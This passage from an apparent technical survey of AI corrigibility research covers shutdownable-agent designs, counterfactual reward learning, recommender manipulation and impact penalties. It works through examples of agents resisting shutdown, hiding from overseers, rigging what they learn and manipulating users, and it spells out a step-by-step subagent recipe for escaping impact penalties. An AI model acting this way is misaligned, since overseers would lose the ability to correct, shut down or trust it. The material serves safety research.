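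To deal with this, Hudson defines a *recursively corrigible* goal as one that is corrigible and gives the agent an incentive to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. The agent gets the power to refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, every agent those create, and so on. It again receives the reward it would expect if it refused every update, plus a bonus for accepting. The correctable helper is therefore worth 11.5 in the calculation.

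To cover the remaining difference of 0.5, Hudson subtracts a penalty from the original goal's value:

R_P(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − δ_P · 1[a is in A]

Here A is the set of actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals, and δ_P must be larger than the most the agent could gain by choosing one of them. A penalty of 1 lowers the value of building the uncorrectable helper to 11, so the agent builds the correctable one. Hudson then applies the transformation to this new goal.

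The proof takes A as given, although nobody has completely defined what counts as creating an agent. If a script could do the helper's job without counting as an agent, it would still be worth 12, and the agent would write the script. Hudson notes that the more useful helpers are, the more the agent gains by finding a loophole like this. Hudson doubts anyone will find a complete definition, but hopes a system could learn the category from examples, and would rather the system penalized too many actions than too few. Updating a helper would also require approval from every active agent above it, so one malfunctioning agent could block the update.

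### Harm before an update arrives

After the transformation, an agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would stop partway through taking over the world if somebody said "please stop" through a designated channel. But somebody has to notice the takeover in time, and until then the agent pursues it as effectively as before, because the theorem guarantees that the transformation doesn't reduce performance before the first request. Hudson accepts that an agent may do permanent damage before anybody updates it. People may also depend on a harmful system so heavily that turning it off would be worse, or may not understand its work well enough to know what update to send. Hudson suggests combining the transformation with separate methods that make agents cautious.

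Shutting down can do damage, and Hudson relies on the original goal to prevent this, so that goal would need careful design. Because Q(s, a₀) assumes that the agent refuses, a penalty for damage after a shutdown would never be counted. Like an agent with effective disbelief, Hudson's agent would take no precautions for its own shutdown. Holtman's penalty for being unable to shut down properly would still work, because it applies at every step before a shutdown.

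### Agents that ignore how long they will run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), which requires no option to refuse. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before then. The agent can prefer a two-step trajectory in which it makes three paperclips to a two-step trajectory in which it makes two, but it has no preference between a two-step trajectory and a one-step trajectory.

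Thornley argues that a competent agent with these preferences won't give anything up to change how long it is likely to run. This property is called *Neutrality*. Similarly, someone who doesn't mind which flavor of ice cream they get from a spinning wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. In Thornley's main example, the agent cares only about paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it, but it loses one paperclip by resisting.

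| Action | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance of two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. An agent with Neutrality compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at each length, so this agent allows it.

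Sometimes one action is better for short runs and another for long ones. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 in the next step if it is still running. Thornley derives a stronger rule for such cases, *Neutrality+*. Under this rule, the agent adds up an action's value at every possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. If a dollar counts the same at each length, taking the money scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

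Thornley argues for the design partly on the grounds that it has few requirements. Developers could give the agent almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, as long as it doesn't value resisting shutdown for its own sake. Even an agent with a bad goal would normally allow shutdown, because resisting nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that it could have spent on the goal. It would also have no reason to spend extra resources to build helpers in secret, and an exact copy would have the same preferences.

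Hudson objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose an agent has a one in a million chance of running beyond the current step. It can make 10 paperclips now, or start a project that yields nothing now and 100 if it survives. Under Neutrality+, making paperclips now scores 10 + 10 = 20 and the project scores 0 + 100 = 100, so the agent starts the project even though it yields only 0.0001 paperclips on average.

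The same rule can favor resistance. In a case Thornley describes, an agent would see surviving after it resisted as evidence that it is powerful, and so would expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Neutrality no longer determines the choice, and Neutrality+ favors resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a very weak attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent then expected 11 paperclips, it would choose the weak attempt, which in Thornley's example raises its chance of surviving from 10% to only 10.01%. This reply is reassuring only if attempts that take little effort rarely work, and an agent with access to its own control software might need just one command.

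Thornley's agent can also block a shutdown by accident. It might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley recommends giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. Hudson's agent needs the same precaution when blocking would not reduce its reward.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their reward penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so that it learns to vary the length at random. In small gridworlds, their agents did this almost perfectly and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

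In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers the resulting loss of performance too great. In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five, giving the agent time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one trained as Cullen and colleagues propose presses it only half the time, and would do so even if the longer run offered a thousand coins.

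Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replies to a similar comparison that the person in it prefers one outcome to the other, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one. The agent's choices are therefore consistent, but its users may care a lot about whether it runs long enough to finish. If a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a delivery robot with Neutrality wouldn't spend a minute recharging just to keep running.

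## Replacing what people say with what they would have said

An agent that accepts every correction can still influence which corrections people send. Several designs remove the agent's reason to do so by making its goal depend on what people would have said or wanted if it had behaved in some fixed way.

### The policy counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke return to their concert robot, which gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks later. In the full version, selling a drink to a guest without a wristband costs the robot 1, and so does asking a guest for ID. Let X be the event "this guest has a wristband." Since the robot can bring X about, the designer replaces it with Y, "this guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID." This is the *policy counterfactual*:

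R(Y) = I_Y · R₀ + (1 − I_Y) · R₁

R₀ is the reward if X would have happened under the default policy π₀, and R₁ is the reward if it wouldn't have. I_Y is the probability that X would have happened under π₀. To find I_Y, the robot works out how likely each starting situation is, given its observations, and how likely X is from each one under π₀.

A robot that always checked ID would give wristbands to all adults and no minors, so I_Y is the probability that the guest is an adult. Half the guests are adults, and two-thirds of guests look their age. Selling a drink to somebody who looks adult is therefore worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average, and selling one to somebody who looks younger is worth −1/3. Handing out a wristband doesn't change either figure, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. It never has to carry out π₀, which would lower its utility by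 1 per guest. The design removes the robot's incentive to cheat but doesn't make it better at judging age, so about a third of the guests it serves are still minors.

### When an agent can rig what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function from people while already acting on it. After a complete history h of actions and observations, the learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability, P(R | h).

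The process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it should expect to end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, that the agent can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments μ

In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on the parents.

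| The parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Answer independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. If asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, the child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, even though the penalty makes asking her worse for both a future banker and a future doctor.

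An agent can also exploit a process that it can't rig. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

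Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward function that the agent would have learned under a default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize whatever reward people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what people would have written.

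The experiment used a gridworld where money and a stethoscope each lay one step away, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to go straight to the mother. When both parents were certain to say "doctor," an ordinary agent avoided asking them, so it remained undecided between the two careers. It took the money, which it valued at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step), but under the doctor reward it earned −0.1. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

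When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and its score averaged 2.45. The counterfactual agent asked the mother and averaged 5.0. These scores show that the counterfactual agent couldn't game the definition of its goal, but they don't show that the mother was the right person to ask, because the scoring and the goal are both based on treating her answer as correct.

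### Cutting the path through a person's opinions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, replace only part of what leads to the reward. They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's opinions are an example. A news feed that earns reward for clicks can get them in two ways:

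posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

On the upper path, the feed shows people what they already want to read. On the lower one, it turns them into people who click more. A *path-specific objective* counts only the clicks from the upper path. It scores an action as if the user's opinions had followed their natural course, while everything else responds to what the feed really did:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

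Here U is the usual total reward, Z is the delicate variable, and Z_ā is the course Z would have taken after a default action ā.

In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Holtman illustrates the effect with a feed that suggests five posts in a row to a user who leaves at the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking a first panda post, but that first panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every panda post after it.

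| Feed | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary system shows pandas, whereas a path-specific one shows cats. Changing opinions cannot raise the path-specific system's score, so it has no *instrumental control incentive* over them, in the terminology of *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021).

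The system still reacts when a delicate variable changes for other reasons. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' simulations, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns a reward of 10 and the long path earns 1, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path, and its objective gives it no reason to help them out of the river.

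### Changing people as a side effect

Suppose the feed can also show extreme political posts. With their original opinions, the user would click each of these with probability 60%, and each one makes their opinions more extreme. Five such posts score 1.38, so the path-specific system chooses them over cats. Radicalizing the user doesn't raise the score, since a feed that got the same number of clicks without changing anybody's opinions would score the same, but the system does it anyway. The system fully meets the condition, which doesn't limit how far the user's opinions move.

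Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and mention a radicalizing feed as a possible failure. They expect their method to be safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning it is rarely harmed unless somebody is trying to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions, but they know of no way to prove that a variable is stable.

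This defense is reasonable but incomplete. A system that searches for ways to change people is likely to find more effective ones than a system that changes them by accident. But a popular feed can accidentally change millions of people, all in the same direction.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in an existing simulation of a recommender system, where users become more interested in any topic they see. The objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Preferences still drifted because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

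*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the term *impact incentive* for any tendency to influence a variable, whether as a means to reward or as a side effect. Path-specific objectives remove only the influence that serves as a means, so users might have to limit the side effects themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences. It finds that users who adapt how often they do this can limit drift in their preferences better than users who ignore a fixed share of recommendations.

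### Objections that carry no weight

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an objective that judges each action by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but never gets started. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate it. If left alone, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant scores best by turning him into one and keeping him at it, even though this leaves him 10 worse off per step by his new preferences. His complaints don't affect the assistant's score, because he wouldn't have made them if the assistant had left him alone.

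Under all these designs, the system treats what a user actually says only as evidence of what they would have said under the default policy. If a user says "I've never liked pandas," the system learns something about their original opinions and should act on it. If they say "What you showed me this week was upsetting," the system disregards it, because they are reacting to something the system did and wouldn't have said it under the default policy. This rule stops an agent from benefiting from approval it has manufactured, but it also lets the agent ignore complaints about its own misconduct.

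Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the policy counterfactual is no use if people need actual control over the agent. For that they propose a *causal counterfactual*, which ties the reward to two events, Y₁ and Y₀, whose probabilities the agent can't change. The probability of Y₁ can't exceed the lowest probability to which the agent could reduce X, and the probability of Y₀ can't exceed the lowest to which it could reduce the chance that X doesn't happen. If X is the event that people have sent an instruction, then once they have sent it, Y₀ is impossible and only the reward attached to Y₁ affects what the agent does, so the instruction works in the real world. However, the designer has to find suitable events. For the concert robot, they are the random checks in which a human finds that a guest is or isn't an adult.

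Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent."

### Choosing the default

Suppose the default policy in the gridworld were to walk straight to the money without asking anybody. An agent following it would never learn which career was right, so the real agent would treat both as equally likely to be right, whatever its parents thought, and would always take the money. This process is uninfluenceable by definition, but the parents have no influence on it either.

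The envelope has the same problem. If people would have written nothing without the agent's prompting, the envelope is empty, and the agent's goal depends on whatever rule its designers wrote for empty envelopes. This could easily happen with an assistant, since people often form a view only when someone asks them or shows them the options.

A better default would be to consult people carefully. As with the ID checks, the agent only has to predict the result, so the consultation can be far too expensive to hold every time. Designers could actually hold a random sample of these consultations, as in Christiano's counterfactual oversight. They would still have to decide whom to ask and how to word the questions, and those decisions could determine the answer.

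For opinions and tastes, the default describes how a person would have changed anyway. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy. If that is impossible, they suggest using a rule for how the opinion or taste usually develops, or freezing it at its present value. Freezing is the simplest option, but it ignores every change of mind.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a recommender that picks items at random to stand in for a natural course. They trained recommenders on simulated users and used different sets of preferences to score the items those users chose.

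| Preferences used to score the items | Trained for engagement alone | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Those users developed with this recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender gave people things they would have disliked if it hadn't changed them. Training on all three scores largely corrected this, though it reduced engagement somewhat. But this training only discourages changes that make people choose items their other selves would value less, so it wouldn't penalize a change that left those choices alone. The random baseline isn't neutral either, since simulated users who saw random items drifted away from where the trained recommenders pushed them. The researchers had also chosen a setting in which a recommender could gain by manipulating its users.

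A stricter rule would require people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. Carroll, Foote and colleagues found that in most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing. The rule would also exclude a tutor or therapist whose users want to change.

### Estimating a course that nobody observed

Even with a sensible default, the system has to estimate what would happen if one thing changed and another didn't. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a game that matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive mace. The new player loses, concludes that the mace is better than a cheaper sword of equal power, and buys it. The designers therefore tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

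But the match also taught the player how to fight with a mace. In the data, players who learn to use a mace always come to rank it higher too, so two models of why players buy a weapon fit equally well. In one, the ranking drives purchases, so the system predicts that the player will buy the sword, and the safeguard works. In the other, knowledge drives purchases, so the system predicts that the player will buy the mace anyway and keeps showing maces as before. A large dataset might include an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. The system could then base its treatment of every player on this one artist.

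One of the method's developers replied to this criticism that removing an incentive was never meant to rule out side effects. Armstrong thought the problem was more serious, because the system could learn to behave just as if it were manipulating players on purpose. Holtman noted that the method resembles counterfactual planning and showed that designers could also protect the player's knowledge. But each variable they protect makes the system worse at increasing purchases, and Holtman remarked that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to make it worse.

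More data can't fully solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't measure a path-specific effect over more than one step. An early click affects later clicks both directly and through the user's opinions, and nobody can run a trial on real people in which their opinions respond to one history and everything else responds to another. A simulator can run that trial, but its results are only as accurate as its model of people.

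Services have some data on what people do when left alone. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) trains a model on records of cases in which a streaming service held back a recommendation. The model predicts what each user would do with and without a recommendation. The aim is the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues', since the service wants to change what people do and avoid recommending content to users who would have streamed it anyway. The same records could help estimate a natural course. But a user who misses one recommendation has still been influenced by all the earlier ones, so we can learn little from these records about what that person would be like if the service didn't exist.

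Studies of language models face a similar choice of baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared talking with an AI to reading flip cards. On health questions, a model that researchers had explicitly steered reversed people's beliefs more often than the cards did. A model without explicit steering was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. Since the cards can also change beliefs, neither result shows what people would have believed without the cards or the AI.

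## Penalties that compare each action with doing nothing

A baseline can also describe the world as a whole, not just what people would have said or wanted. An agent with an *impact penalty* maximizes its task reward minus a weighted measure of how far it has moved the world from a hypothetical baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

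r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the distance between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the penalty for breaking something is 5. The agent will go around a vase if walking through it would save time worth a reward of 1, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is 50.

### Why the baseline moves with the agent

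The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. But the world also changes on its own, and an agent with this baseline has a reason to prevent those changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

The penalty can instead compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since it was switched on. This solves the problem, because the customer then eats the sushi in both histories. However, it gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work, which is called *offsetting*. In another simulation, an agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts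 as an impact at every later step. If the penalty for this is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid up to 15 in penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent it. The baseline is now the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, at the step that earns the 50. After that, the vase is safe whether or not the agent acts, so leaving it alone adds no penalty. The agent also isn't penalized for what people later do in response to its actions.

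Doing nothing can be harmful, though. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Attainable utility preservation

Krakovna and colleagues measure distance by *relative reachability*. For every possible state x, R(s; x) is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the more easily the agent can get from s to x. The penalty is the average loss compared with the baseline:

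d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where N is the number of states. A simpler measure asks only how easily the agent could return to the baseline state. That measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent breaks one vase, so breaking 99 more costs nothing. Relative reachability keeps rising, because each broken vase puts more states out of reach.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect on the i-th of these if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

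Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ is the weight. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose an agent could score 10, 10 and 20 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, but 2, 9 and 20 after breaking a machine. The penalty is 8 + 1 + 0 = 9, and with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 9/40, or about 0.15.

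Turner and colleagues expect designers to get the task reward wrong and correct it later. The agent should then still be able to do well on the corrected reward. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected reward will be, but an agent that has smashed the equipment will do worse on many goals, probably including the right one. In their experiments, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that it discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its overseers greatly increases its ability to achieve nearly every goal. A penalty for losses alone would not count this increase.

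Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, involving a crate that could get stuck in a corner, a person in the way, an off switch, a vase on a belt and a moving pallet. The version that planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests. A version that penalized only losses disabled its off switch, and one that compared the present with having done nothing from the start put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability, which then had both features, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

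A version of AUP that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 250. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is 1. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with an actual shutdown, it would be 250.

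### The subagent that waits two turns

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong describes a gridworld in which an agent gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. Three parts lie next to the agent, and it can build a second robot from them. This robot is a *subagent*, a system that the agent builds or programs to act on its own. The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button.

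Suppose the agent is eight moves from the red button and γ is 0.9. If it heads straight there, it collects the reward on its eighth action, and the reward is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478. If it does nothing for one step first, the reward comes one action later and is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.430. The table compares each action with doing nothing.

| The agent's action | Red-button value after this action | Red-button value after doing nothing | Penalty |
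|---|---|---|---|
| Step toward the red button | 0.478 | 0.430 | 0.048 |
| Step away from it | 0.387 | 0.430 | 0.043 |
| Join the robot parts | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Program the subagent | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Attach its legs and switch it on | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Do nothing from then on | Any value | The same value | 0 |

The agent incurs no penalty for joining the parts because it stays where it is. Whether it builds or waits that turn, it is still eight moves from the red button, and walking there is still the fastest way to earn the auxiliary reward.

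The agent then gives the subagent this program: "On your first two turns, do nothing. After that, do what you please." The subagent can't reach the red button any sooner than the agent would, and it doesn't get in the way if the agent heads there. The value stays at 0.430 when the agent writes the program and when it switches the subagent on.

From then on, the agent does nothing (∅), so the penalty is |Q(s, ∅) − Q(s, ∅)|, which is zero in every state. Two turns later, the subagent can press the blue button, and the agent collects the reward. If the subagent also made the red button unreachable, both terms would fall to zero, and the penalty would still be zero.

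Two idle turns aren't enough for every plan. If the subagent were certain to wall off the red button on its fifth turn, the agent could no longer get there in time. Switching the subagent on would then lower the red-button value from 0.430 to 0 and incur a penalty of 0.430. The program therefore needs a condition that if the agent ever heads for the red button, the subagent must help or hinder it just enough to keep the agent's expected score the same. Once the agent is clearly not heading there, the subagent can act freely. The agent never heads there, so the condition never restricts what the subagent actually does.

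The general recipe is as follows.

1. Build the subagent through steps that leave the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal the same as if it had paused.
2. Program the subagent to preserve those prospects if the agent pursues an auxiliary goal.
3. Do nothing from then on.

An *Appendix* to the same series of posts shows how powerful a subagent can become this way. Alcoves along a corridor contain teleporters, and any robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on. A robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, so moving closer to or farther from a teleporter incurs a penalty. If the penalty weight is large enough, the agent zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter.

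If the agent builds a subagent first, the subagent can walk into an alcove and teleport straight to the blue button. The agent stays two moves from a teleporter, so building the subagent incurs no penalty. The subagent could even promise to teleport the agent to the red button in two turns whenever the agent asks. This would keep the agent's measured power constant, even though the agent never asks.

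### What the subagent still can't do

The penalty still restricts the subagent. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and the agent is about to switch on a subagent that will make a million of them. The agent could then get those paperclips just by watching, so switching the subagent on would raise the agent's score on that goal and incur a penalty. Each additional auxiliary goal rules out more programs for the subagent. If the two could make more paperclips together than the agent could alone, the subagent would also have to hold back whenever the agent made any.

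Armstrong accepts that a large set of goals would impose many constraints, but expects a capable agent to find ways to satisfy them, since a human has already found some by hand. Building the subagent can also incur a penalty, as long as it is smaller than the total penalty for doing the job directly. If working directly incurs a penalty of 0.1 on each of 100 steps, the total is 10. An agent that incurs a penalty of 2 for building a subagent and none afterward has a lower total. This argument is strongest for long jobs, where the agent avoids many later penalties.

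The agent can still avoid the penalty if its own task is added to the auxiliary set. Adding the task should penalize building a subagent that does it well, because that subagent would raise the agent's score on the task. But the agent can program the subagent to waste one turn if the agent finishes building it on schedule, and to start immediately if the agent finishes a turn late. The subagent then presses the blue button at the same time either way, so building and pausing have the same value and the penalty is zero.

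A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a simpler way to get around the penalty for a particular auxiliary goal. The agent can build and release a subagent that is slightly worse at the goal than the agent is. This works for the red button, which only one robot needs to reach. The agent could already reach the button sooner than the subagent can, so the subagent doesn't raise the agent's attainable score.

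### Whose ability the penalty measures

Words like "I" and "here" are *indexical*, meaning that what they refer to depends on who says them and where. AUP is indexical in a similar sense, because Qᵢ measures what one particular agent could achieve if it switched to goal i. Suppose the subagent is one step from the red button while the agent is still eight steps away. The red-button value is 0.478 because the penalty measures the agent's ability, whereas it would be 1 if the penalty measured the subagent's.

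The subagent's abilities count toward the penalty only if the agent can use them. If the agent could shout "go to the red button" and the subagent would obey, the agent's own red-button value would rise. So to gain power without a penalty, the agent has to give up some control over what it builds. This limits what the agent can do with a subagent, but it is bad for safety, since people may be unable to stop the subagent by giving orders to the agent.

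Designers could try to include the subagent's ability in the penalty, but they would first have to define what a subagent is and what it could have done. Armstrong points out that the agent could use a boulder instead of a subagent, rolling it past the red button and onto the blue one. It makes little sense to ask how well the boulder would do if it decided to go for the red button. The same problem largely applies to a subagent with a fixed program, since its program determines its path just as momentum determines the boulder's.

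Even without a second machine, an agent that can disable its own ability to turn while walking can walk straight past the red button without ever becoming able to step on it. More generally, Armstrong argues that penalizing an agent for what it could do in the future gives it an incentive to restrict its own future actions.

Turner wrote under the *Appendix* that the agent can make the formal measure of its power diverge from its real power, and called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement." Commenters disagreed about the remedy. One compared the agent to parents whose son breaks a vase, and argued that deciding who is responsible takes detailed knowledge of the situation, which a short formula doesn't contain. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. The comparison points to a real difficulty,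 because the stepwise baseline leaves out what people do after the agent acts, which is one of its advantages, but for the same reason it leaves out what a subagent does.

A *non-indexical* measure doesn't refer to any particular agent. One example is *twenty billion questions*, which compares the expected values of a very large number of variables describing the world. Suppose one variable is the number of intact vases in a building, and a subagent breaks 5 of the 20. This measure fails too with the stepwise baseline, because while the agent does nothing, the actual state and the baseline state both have 15 intact vases, so the penalty is zero.

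The result changes if the baseline is a history in which the agent did nothing from the start and so never built the subagent. The penalty then compares 15 vases with 20 and counts all five broken ones, regardless of who broke them. With AUP and this baseline, the subagent must avoid changing how well the auxiliary goals turn out, but it can still gain the power to change them. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the purpose of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. AUP is meant to limit the agent's power, while relative reachability is meant to preserve the agent's access to many states, which a subagent doesn't help the agent avoid doing. A non-indexical measure with a fixed baseline prevents the agent from using a subagent to escape the penalty, but it restores the incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

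Another way to avoid relying on the agent's own ability is to consider someone else's future directly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how neural networks could learn to care for others, notes that AUP protects the agent's own options. The paper's design first rules out actions that would unacceptably harm the recipient of care, then lets the agent pursue other objectives only among the remaining actions.

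### Scores from outside overseers

Researchers still use AUP's penalty, though they have changed what it measures. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the agent's Q-values with scores from outside overseers. At each step, a capable agent proposes several actions and assigns each a utility, U(s, a). Overseers, which can be weaker AI models, then score the proposals. The system carries out the action with the highest value of

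U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the i-th overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a human.

After each step, the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the loss it observed, α is the rate of harm that the operators will accept, and η is the step size. In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so a run of 20 actions with one harmful action has no net effect on λ.

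Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that every other action receives some penalty. A large enough λ then makes the system choose the baseline every time.

The test used 300 real programming problems. An AI agent wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it was given a hidden instruction to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The baseline was the patch that took the least effort. Ten overseers, all running a weaker model, reviewed each patch alongside a few random files from the project. The last column of the table, a calculation added for comparison, shows how many problems a system would solve by choosing randomly between the most and least thorough patches, with the same rate of planted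 vulnerabilities.

| Method | Vulnerable patches chosen | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough patch | 0% | 12.0% | n/a |
| Overseers, α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Overseers, α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Overseers, α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | n/a |

The system stayed close to its targets, but the overseers added little, beating random choice by between one and four problems out of 300. Most of the safety in this test came from choosing the thorough patch less often rather than from recognizing which patches were bad.

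The scores were more useful in a text-based adventure game with moral choices. With a target of 15%, the system had an ethical violation rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an unconstrained agent, and earned about as much reward (55.5 points versus 54.0). Mixing unconstrained games with games in which the agent always took the safest action would have earned only about 46 points at the same violation rate.

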